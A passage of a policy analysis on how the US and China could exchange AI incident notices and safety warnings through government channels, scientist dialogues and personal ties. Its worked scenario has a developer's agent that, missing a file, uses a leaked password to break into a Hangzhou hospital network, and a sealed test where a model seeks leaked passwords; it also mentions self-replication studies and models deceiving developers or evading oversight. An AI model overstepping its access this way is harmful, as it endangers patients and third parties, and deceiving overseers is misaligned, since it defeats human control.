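- **Shared risks.** The channel would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by groups other than governments. It would exclude clearly hostile acts by either state.
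- **Routine use.** The two sides would exchange ordinary messages regularly so that the system still worked in an emergency.

A framework with three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case.

The choice of hosts makes sense. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification system, and CAISI has agreements to test models from the main American developers before release. The Cyberspace Administration reviews Chinese models before release and is close to senior leaders, so a technical warning could reach them without first passing up through the political system. The main drawback is that a Chinese regulator, like Chinese companies, might fear that anything it sent to CAISI would reach the officials who enforce export controls.

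Voluntary notices avoid the binding rules that Washington dislikes, but they also let a government stay silent when it wants to. Yuyuan Tantian's proposal would penalize late reports, which gives a government a reason to claim that an incident was too small to count. A voluntary channel is probably the better start, since the two countries have no neutral body that could judge a violation.

Elmgren and Koh expect some Americans to object that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has over earlier channels. They answer that neither government can easily use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. They point out that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries, and that Xi has spoken about the danger of losing control of technology. Their argument is reasonable for a channel that deals only with accidents, but it would be weaker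 if the talks also covered Chinese access to American models or chips.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) sets out a second IAPS design, which relies more on regular meetings. It takes lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Global Times (2026) reported that those officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, only days after the new chip rules. Regular meetings can evidently survive a trade dispute, but some political disputes still stop them. China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

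### The earlier hotlines

The United States and China already have two emergency lines. The one between their capitals dates to 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link, which connects their militaries, dates to 2008 (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

The hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001. Elmgren and Koh report that hotline calls went unanswered after both events. China also did not use the defence line during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even when both militaries are willing to talk, they need 48 hours' notice to set up a call on it.

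The defence line has reportedly worked at least once. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl cautions that hotlines are hard to judge from outside because most of what passes over them is secret.

The unanswered calls are a strong reason to doubt that an AI channel would work in a political crisis, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would work after an accident. A call requires someone to answer, and that person may have to speak for the government before it has decided what to say. A written notice can help even if nobody replies, as long as a technician reads it and passes on the facts. The AI channel should therefore use written messages by default and calls for questions.

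Some experts expect little more than talks. Chan told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

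### An agent in a hospital

Suppose the two governments have adopted the first IAPS design. At 5 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco (8 p.m. in Washington and 9 a.m. Saturday in Beijing), an American developer's agent is missing a file it needs for a training task. It looks for the file online, finds a leaked password and uses it to enter the network of a hospital in Hangzhou.

| Hour | What happens | Who knows | Who must tell whom |
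|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the network | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2 | The appointment system slows, and staff find an intruder using an American internet address | The hospital | The hospital must tell the Chinese authorities within one or four hours, if the damage is serious enough |
| 4 | Chinese officials receive the hospital's report | The hospital and Beijing | Beijing has no duty to ask Washington about it |
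| 5 | The developer's monitoring raises an alarm, and an engineer stops the agent | The developer too, but it doesn't know about the hospital's report | If lives are in danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an American authority |
| 7 | The developer's lawyers agree to call CAISI | Washington too | Washington may tell Beijing but doesn't have to |
| 8 | The State Department sends a notice | Washington and the developer | The Chinese recipient should pass it to the regulator |
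| 9 | The regulator matches the notice to the hospital's report | Everyone | The regulator should tell the hospital what to check |

From hour 4 to hour 9, Chinese officials know that someone in the United States has broken into a hospital, but they don't know why. An expert quoted in AI Safety in China has warned that people could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and they would be most likely to do so during these hours. The developer could correct the mistake from hour 5 onward. Most of the remaining delay occurs inside the United States, where an engineer has to persuade lawyers to call the government late on a Friday night. It would save more time if the company had promised in advance to call CAISI within 30 minutes than if the capitals had a faster line, which would save at most an hour or so.

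If the State Department had to use the defence line and give 48 hours' notice, the call could not take place before hour 56 (5 p.m. on Monday in Beijing).

The first message could be this short:

> At about 09:00 Beijing time on Saturday, an AI agent run by an American company entered a network that appears to belong to a hospital in Hangzhou. The company stopped the agent at 14:00. The US government did not order this. The agent used the internet addresses listed below and may have copied or changed files. We do not yet know the cause. Please ask the hospital to check its patient records and change its passwords. We will send an update by 23:00.

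This stretches the rule against attribution. The message doesn't name the company or blame anyone, but it identifies the agent as American, and it wouldn't reassure anyone otherwise. A government could reasonably make that admission about its own country's systems while refusing to let the channel be used to judge other countries' systems.

A government that had deliberately attacked the hospital could send the same message. The hospital could use the listed addresses and times to confirm that the notice describes the right intruder, but they couldn't prove that the break-in was an accident. To judge that, Beijing would have to look at what the agent did. Searching for one file and leaving the rest alone would support the American account, but planting software for later use would not.

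If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computer systems, the developer might have to tell the Chinese government within four hours. Chinese officials could then know the cause before the American government had heard about the break-in. How soon they told the American government would depend on how long they took to agree to admit the agent's role.

### A result with no victim

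Suppose that, a month before the hospital incident, the same developer had noticed in a sealed test that its model looked for leaked passwords whenever it lacked a file. The test used imitation websites, so the model entered nobody's network. This warning would be more useful to Chinese developers than the later notice, because they could test their own models for the same behavior before any hospital was harmed, but the incident channel would probably not carry it.

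Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that develop slowly. Their definition might not even cover the Hangzhou break-in if it affected only one hospital.

| Event | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Elmgren and Koh: urgent, large-scale response |
|---|---|---|---|
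| An agent shuts down several hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent copies files from one hospital | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent leaves its test environment but stays on its developer's network | No | No | No |
| A model looks for leaked passwords in a sealed test | No | No | No |

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, comes closest to including the last two. She divides possible incidents into deliberate attacks that use AI, and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. Her second category could cover a strange result in a laboratory. But it is too broad to use as a trigger, because researchers see unexpected behaviour every day.

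There are good reasons to keep an emergency channel narrow. Officials who received dozens of laboratory results a week might overlook the one message about a hospital. A notice of an incident also reveals little that the victim couldn't discover, while a laboratory result may tell the other country what a secret model can do. To carry such results, the two governments would have to add several things to the channel:

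- **A separate category for early warnings**, so that nobody mistakes a test result for an emergency. Days would be fast enough for most of them.
- **A trigger that people can observe.** For instance, a developer might have to consider a warning whenever it stopped a training run or delayed a release because of something its model did.
- **A way for the result to reach the government.** Current Chinese rules and California's law would both probably miss the password result, so companies would need a new duty or a safe way to volunteer it.
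- **A different first message.** As well as describing the behaviour, it would include a simple test for it.
- **A promise to forward the warning to developers**, since a regulator in Beijing can't retrain a model.

The regular dialogue may be a better place for these warnings than the emergency line. Bessent expects the two countries to compare how they test models before release, and a worrying test result would fit into that discussion. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, similarly proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. But a dialogue that meets every two months could deliver a warning after the model it concerns is on sale.

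Elmgren and Koh's idea of routine use offers a way round this, because laboratory findings could serve as the routine messages. The governments could begin with results that a developer already plans to publish. If CAISI sent the Chinese regulator a summary a few days before publication, it would reveal almost nothing that wasn't about to become public, and the regulator would have a named person to ask about the test.

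## What scientist dialogues have carried

Track II dialogues are meetings where American and Chinese scientists and former officials talk without representing their governments. Participants could use them to share a worrying laboratory result that the official incident channel does not cover. Since 2019 the dialogues have produced joint statements, a glossary and early discussion of a principle that both presidents later endorsed. There is no public evidence that anyone has used one to share an unpublished safety finding.

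### How a Track II dialogue works

A university, think tank or charity usually organises the talks, and a foundation pays. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings, 2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which takes place in neutral countries. Participants are mostly academics, think-tank staff and retired officials, and they attend as private individuals. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an IAPS guide, uses the term "track 1.5" for unofficial talks that some serving officials join.

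Many such meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier to admit a failure, but it also makes the admission less useful as a warning, because an engineer who hears second-hand that "a developer" lost control of an agent can't ask that developer for the logs.

Governments can ignore the results of these dialogues. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". He argues that serving officials don't have time to discuss one subject for 100 hours, so they rely on outsiders to explore ideas they can then adopt or drop. Companies hear about the results less regularly, mainly when organisers arrange for the scientists to meet executives.

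### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in 2023. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao founded it with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum runs it. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

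| Meeting | Date | What the scientists called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Global coordination on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines against self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, incident reporting and an international body of safety authorities |
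| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, and red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Tests and delayed release for models with strong cyber skills, and sharing of information about attacks |

IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), covers warnings in the most detail. It defines an early-warning threshold as a level of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing, but once a model passes it, governments could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe, before training continues. The statement sets no specific thresholds, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether its model had crossed one.

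The London statement is more specific about what should happen. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries it in Chinese and English. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a legal compact. They also want governments to share "threat indicators", signs that someone is using AI for an attack, and they call arrangements between the leading AI countries "essential". This would help with misuse, but it wouldn't cover a model that deceives its developer in a closed test.

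The Beijing, Venice and London statements are recommendations, mostly to governments, and none commits its signatories to warn one another. Their wording can also be disputed. The Beijing scientists said in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Nine months later, the Fudan team announced that two systems had crossed this red line, but one could object that the team's instruction to self-replicate was explicit approval.

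### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings staff proposed this dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a conference in July 2019, and the first round took place that October, four years before IDAIS began. It covers AI in national security, particularly its military uses. By January 2025 there had been 11 rounds, according to participants in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, helped start the dialogue while he worked at Brookings.

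The two teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this privacy helped build trust, as did dinners and side conversations. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood certain subjects, and he considers those on how AI can fail among the most useful. Each country has a reason to cut corners on safety if it believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and won't take precautions. A well-informed memo from the other side weakens that belief.

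The teams then spent years on a glossary, published in August 2024 as parallel lists of terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher in the working group, says that for a phrase like "meaningful human control" they wanted both to agree on a definition and to find out why their definitions differed.

The third method was the war game. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios, such as an AI-enabled weapon going off by accident, in which nobody could tell which country the weapon belonged to. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, so each could see what worried the other.

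In September 2026, ahead of the Washington summit, two members of the dialogue published proposals, which the Straits Times describes in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for red lines around nuclear command, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the papers. Both papers deal with what armies should do, so even if both governments adopted them in full, that would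 not help a developer learn about a fault in a rival's model.

### Closed meetings and joint reports

Staff of leading AI companies have met Chinese experts more directly. The press reported in early 2024 on private meetings in Geneva, and an article carried by Today in the Markets that March said such companies had met Chinese AI experts "behind closed doors in recent months". An unpublished finding is more likely to pass between the countries at meetings like these than at a conference of professors. But a participant who shared one would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of evidence that this happened is only weak evidence that it didn't.

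Researchers from both countries also write reports together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its authors, alongside Russell. Singapore hosts another effort, which produced SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) followed a second meeting in May 2026 and listed contributors from Fudan, Zhejiang University and Huawei. Huawei is on the Entity List, but export controls are much looser for work intended for publication, which helps explain why joint reports are more common than private exchanges.

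### Statements, methods and findings

The evidence is strongest for shared statements, since anyone can read them and see who signed. They show that senior scientists in both countries accept that AI could escape human control, which might make a later warning easier to believe.

There is also fair evidence that methods have passed between the two countries. The glossary is public, and both American and Chinese participants have described the war games. However, these are methods for talking about risk, not safeguards that engineers could install or tests they could run.

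The memos on how AI can fail are the closest thing on record to an exchange of unpublished findings. Their authors were mostly security experts explaining what they understood in about 2019, rather than developers reporting what had just gone wrong in their own laboratories. The evidence of deception that scientists discussed in Shanghai in 2025 may have included something new, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives no sign of it.

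### Whether the dialogue produced the nuclear agreement

Participants in the Tsinghua dialogue claim some credit for the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American team and was formerly Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy, said the teams had found common ground on this principle and were proud that the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further and attributed the agreement to the glossary published three months earlier.

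Nobody has produced a memo, a draft or an official's account that links the dialogue to the agreement, though the order of events fits and Kahl certainly knew people in the administration. The American half of the agreement also has a simpler explanation. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, so the Biden administration didn't need the dialogue to suggest it. At most, the talks may have helped persuade Beijing that the principle was harmless and that Washington meant it.

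ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) claims more broadly that Track II statements have informed official negotiations. That is plausible, but "informed" can mean anything from negotiators using the statements' wording to receiving them and never reading them.

### The comparison with Pugwash

The scientists in Beijing wrote that scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. Their model was probably the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein urged scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Scientists from both blocs attended as individuals, though some had worked on weapons or advised their leaders.

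Pugwash carried technical ideas as well as statements. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests, and Nikita Khrushchev offered that December to allow a few on Soviet soil. The two governments still couldn't agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

The coded locks on nuclear weapons, which Americans also described at such meetings, are a better precedent for sharing a safety finding. The Kennedy administration had already decided that it wanted the Soviet Union to know about them, and the conferences gave it a discreet way to pass on the information. AI dialogues could carry safety findings in the same way, but no developer seems to have decided to share one.

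### Who is in the room

Few people from AI developers attend the dialogues. Of the 32 people listed as signing the Shanghai statement, only two worked for companies that train large models: Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who had also signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. No signatory on the first four lists gives OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot as an employer. Z.ai's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist in Venice, but nobody from the company is on the Shanghai list. The United States had put Z.ai on the Entity List six months earlier, though that may not be the reason. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists did present their statements to Chinese executives afterwards, but such general statements are a poor substitute for conversations between engineers.

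Participants in these dialogues also have no authority. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who understand frontier AI and the officials who make decisions about it. This gap matters a great deal for an agreement on red lines but much less for a warning, which needs only a recipient who can check a server.

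Some Americans may distrust the Chinese participants because of their ties to the state. Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, who all signed in Shanghai, have government connections, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Wei Kai, who also signed, is at CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, and chairs a working group of the AIIA, the Chinese companies' alliance. The American delegation to the Tsinghua dialogue also includes former officials. These connections are useful when a warning ought to reach Beijing, but they make it dangerous to discuss unrepaired software flaws, which an American developer should keep out of the discussion.

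Another objection is that Americans, who have the stronger models, will teach more than they learn. The Tsinghua dialogue reduced that risk by having both sides write memos and scenarios. Chinese scientists also have findings to offer. Pan Xudong, who led the Fudan self-replication study, signed in Shanghai and contributed to the 2026 Singapore report. But nobody outside these meetings can measure how much each side shared.

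Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and some worry that taking part could make later travel or academic exchanges more difficult. She recommends meeting online or in third countries.

### What an organiser has to decide

Guest and Williams identify two ways a dialogue can leak information. Participants might explain how to build more dangerous systems, or they might reveal how advanced their country's systems already are. The second can happen by accident, for instance when someone mentions which research their company is investing in. It isn't clear that such disclosures make a race more dangerous. They do in one formal model that Guest and Williams discuss, but in a later model they do only when a small lead brings a large advantage. Guest and Williams think the stronger reason for caution is that a rival could exploit what it learns.

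Their list of lower-risk topics gives an organiser several choices, each with a cost.

| What to discuss | Lower-risk option | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Methods that add little capability, such as detecting abnormal behaviour or making models averse to seeking power | Widely used methods that also make models more useful, such as RLHF |
| Tests | How to organise testing, and details of tests for abilities that help a model evade oversight | Details of biological and cyber tests |
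| Accidents | Ways a catastrophe could happen, and recent research on the risks | What went wrong last month inside a company |
| Company practice | Lessons from outside audits and from attacking one's own models | How the company's newest model performed |

The second row is encouraging because a model that hides its behaviour from its developer is the kind of problem that official channels miss. An American and a Chinese laboratory could compare tests for it without discussing pathogens. The third row is more of a problem, since a recent accident is often what the other side most needs to hear about. Schneider's scenarios suggest a way round this. A developer could turn a real failure into a war game, and the players would learn which control had failed without learning which developer was involved. They might assume the failure was fictional, so the organiser would need permission to say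 that something similar had happened.

An organiser must also decide what happens between meetings. The last two gaps between IDAIS meetings were about ten and nine months, while Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six or seven months. A result discovered just after one meeting could therefore go unshared until Chinese developers had models with the same ability. To avoid this, the organiser could ask each developer to name an engineer the others can contact at any time, and have those engineers meet in person at the next dialogue.

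## Researchers with ties to both countries

A Chinese engineer at an American AI company may have shared a university laboratory with someone who now trains models for Alibaba or Moonshot. If one of them found a dangerous fault, they could tell the other within minutes. Many researchers have friends in the other country, but both governments have made these friendships riskier. It is unclear whether anyone has told such a friend about an unpublished safety finding.

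### What a friend can add

Researchers with friends in the other country may already know whom to tell about a safety problem, whereas an institution first has to find someone who will understand the warning. If both people speak Chinese and English, they can quickly settle whether *anquan*, which can mean either, refers to safety or security. If they have worked together, the recipient also knows whether the caller tends to overreact, and might start a test that evening without waiting for proof.

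A friend can also supply details that papers leave out. For example, someone who had built OpenAI's agent scaffold could probably have told the Fudan team in a short call why its self-replication results differed. But the same call could easily have given away methods that make agents more capable.

Co-authors are in the best legal position, because American export rules let them exchange drafts they intend to publish. Former classmates and colleagues are freer to talk about any subject but have less legal protection. Conferences let people make new contacts, though a private conversation there doesn't count as publication.

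Staff who change employer or country take their knowledge with them, but a safety warning that spreads only when someone changes jobs may arrive too late. Staff who move also risk being suspected of theft. In March 2024, American prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024).

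### How many people have such ties

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the main AI conferences. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

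The ten who returned to China include some useful contacts. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote papers with leading AI researchers. If one of those co-authors called him about a fault in Moonshot's Kimi models, the warning would reach the top of the company immediately.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
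| Leading researchers at American institutions who took first degrees in China | 27% (2019) | 38% (2022) |
| Leading researchers who worked at American institutions | 59% (2019) | 42% (2022) |
| Leading researchers who worked at Chinese institutions | 11% (2019) | 28% (2022) |
| DeepSeek authors with an American affiliation at any time | 24% of 201 (April 2025) | 30% of 271 (June 2026) |
| DeepSeek authors with only Chinese affiliations | 55% of 201 (April 2025) | 54% of 271 (June 2026) |

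The 38% in the first row comes from a Paulson Institute study that KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites. By that count, American institutions had slightly more leading researchers from China than from the United States. But according to the study, more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China, which means fewer new friendships between the two countries. The 87% who stayed were already established in 2019, so that figure doesn't tell us much about today's students.

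The figures for DeepSeek come from two studies of the people listed as authors on its main papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to look up those listed on the first five papers. Of the 49 with an American affiliation, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers with 356 authors and found 80 with American experience, most of whom are now in China.

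These numbers probably overstate DeepSeek's useful ties. The 49 authors in the first study had been affiliated with 65 American institutions in 26 states, with no more than three authors at any one institution. Someone who spent a year at a university in Texas doesn't necessarily know anyone at OpenAI. Some of the matches may also be wrong, because a catalogue can mix up people who share a name. The first study lists 15 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations in 2025, including at a children's hospital in Boston and the drug company Otsuka.

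Data on joint papers are patchier. A House of Representatives investigation in December 2025 found more than 4,000 papers from American-funded research in sensitive fields, including AI, with co-authors at Chinese institutions. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* repeats that figure from The Epoch Times. The investigators treated the papers as a security problem, which may discourage scientists from writing more joint papers.

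### Suspicion in the United States

The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors brought high-profile charges against Chinese researchers in the United States, but many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. The survey didn't cover company engineers, who work with more valuable secrets and may well feel more exposed.

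Travel became harder during the same period. Chinese students faced long delays renewing visas, and some researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had searched their own or their friends' phones and computers. MIT Technology Review (2024) described border officers questioning Chinese graduate students and refusing some of them entry. In late 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic.

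American developers now watch their staff more closely too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its employees. The company told investors that people using false identities keep applying for jobs there, and that foreign governments could pressure employees after they join.

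Some public accusations are much less precise. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was 90% sure that China had spies in both companies. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, called the claim irresponsible.

The American government has also shown that it can quickly cut off foreign staff from AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

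Just Security proposes that companies vet people according to how much harm their access could do, instead of excluding foreigners. Staff who use unreleased models or run biological and cyber evaluations would have their "substantive contacts" reviewed. In American arms-export rules, these include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens. This is fairer than judging people by nationality alone, but the staff under review are also the ones most likely to discover a dangerous capability, and a close friend in Beijing could count against them.

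### Travel limits in China

In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026, the government required some top staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any foreign trip. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* says that officials choose staff by their importance to the country as well as by rank, but that it is unclear how many people the rule covers.

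*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel. Chinese state-owned companies are known to hold senior executives' passports. *China Locks Down AI Talent* (AI Tool Briefing) claims that DeepSeek's parent company was informally holding some executives' passports in December 2025, but the source is weak and the claim needs confirmation.

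Since 15 September 2026, the government has also been able to stop people leaving China if they break its rules on importing and exporting technology. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who says outsiders won't know how broadly officials will apply the power until there are cases. An engineer who gives a foreign friend technical advice can't be sure it won't lead to an exit ban.

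These rules don't stop researchers in the two countries from calling each other, but they make it harder to form and keep the friendships that would lead someone to answer. Conferences have also become less dependable places to meet. The NeurIPS 2026 handbook linked to an American sanctions tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference legally had to follow. After a backlash, particularly in China, the organisers blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and reversed the rule, as *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* recounts. The episode still did some damage. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee, wrote afterwards that Chinese researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others", according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

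### How much the channel can carry

None of these studies of researchers' careers records a safety warning passing between friends. The studies weren't designed to find such warnings, and both friends would have good reason to hide one, so the lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that it has never happened. But without a recorded case, nobody should rely on friends to pass warnings on.

Fear may limit the channel more than a shortage of friends does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people who know about a dangerous result each have a friend at a Chinese developer, and that each has a 2% chance of calling. The chance that at least one calls is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a colleague's arrest cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance that anyone calls falls to about 5%, even though all ten still have their friends.

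A call may also achieve little, because the friend has to persuade a manager to delay a release without being able to say where the information came from. The manager might reasonably ask whether the message was genuine. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes hackers who impersonated prominent people to approach American AI policy experts and then tried to break into their cloud accounts. A friend who receives an unexpected warning should therefore call back on a number they already know.

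Personal ties are probably most useful after a company has issued an official warning. By then the company has decided what it is willing to reveal, and a former colleague can tell someone at Alibaba that the warning is worth reading right away.

### An engineer's choice

In the earlier example, an American developer's model looked for leaked passwords in a sealed test. Suppose the engineer who noticed this is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and a former classmate trains agents at a Chinese company that isn't on the Entity List. The American company has not decided whether to publish the result.

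| What the engineer could send | American export law | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a published paper on a similar fault | Allowed | Little, unless the message hints at the secret result |
| One sentence describing the new fault | Probably needs no licence | The job, and with it perhaps the visa |
| The prompts and test logs | May need a licence | The job, a trade-secrets case or prosecution |

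The engineer would be most tempted to send the sentence in the middle row, because it is probably legal to export and could prevent an accident. But the engineer almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, which export law doesn't override. The classmate would also be at risk, because an employer or an official might ask why an American company's employee was sending private warnings. If the engineer worked in China and the classmate in California, the engineer would also have to consider China's vague laws on secrets and espionage, and might lose permission to travel.

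In this case the engineer has time to use a safer route. Nobody is under attack, and Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so two weeks of company review would cost little. The engineer could:

1. **Write a warning that says what to check and leaves out how the company found the fault.** For example: "When an agent can't find a file it needs, check whether it looks for leaked passwords."
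2. **Take the draft to the head of safety and the lawyers**, and ask them to publish it or send it by a certain date.
3. **Send the classmate the link once the warning is public**, add nothing to it, and pass any technical questions to the company.
4. **Get independent legal advice if the company refuses**, before going to a regulator. Protections for whistleblowers generally cover reports to the authorities, and are unlikely to cover a message to a rival's employee.

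If agents were already attacking someone's computers, the engineer should press the company to call the victim and the government immediately. A classmate at an unrelated developer couldn't stop the attack.

A recent public warning set a precedent for withholding the finding behind it. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American companies urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer form of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The National Security Agency said that AI companies' discoveries threatened systems now in use, but neither it nor the companies said what the discoveries were. The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) made the advice available to readers in Hong Kong, and anyone in Beijing could follow it too. The flaw was easy to keep secret because the remedy already existed. A warning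 about a model's behaviour would usually have to reveal more, because the recipient needs to know what to test for.

### Who carries the risk

Relying on personal ties is unfair to the people who have them. If a Chinese-born engineer's private warning prevented an accident, both countries would benefit, but only the engineer could lose a job, a visa or the freedom to travel. An American-born colleague who sent the same warning would break the same confidentiality agreement but would probably face less suspicion. If the practice became known, security staff would have a new reason to question every employee with friends in China, including those who had never discussed work with them.

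Even if some researchers want to take this risk, that doesn't justify a company or government building its plans around them. They are adults, and some might feel worse for staying silent, so those who choose to take the risk deserve respect. A company that wants to use its employees' friendships should send the warning in its own name. It could then ask for volunteers of any background to call people they know, give them written permission and an approved text, and promise that the call won't count against them in later vetting. The company can't make that promise for the FBI or a Chinese ministry, so employees must be free to refuse.

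## Whether a warning from a rival is believed and acted on

A warning may change nothing even if it reaches the right engineer at a rival company. The engineer may suspect the sender of exaggerating to slow the company down, or may believe the warning but lack the staff, chips or time to respond.

### Why a true warning may not convince

American and Chinese developers each gain if the other delays a model, so a company might send a warning because it has found a danger or because it wants its rival to lose a few weeks. The recipient can't tell which, and has to estimate how often a company in the sender's position would send a warning for each reason.

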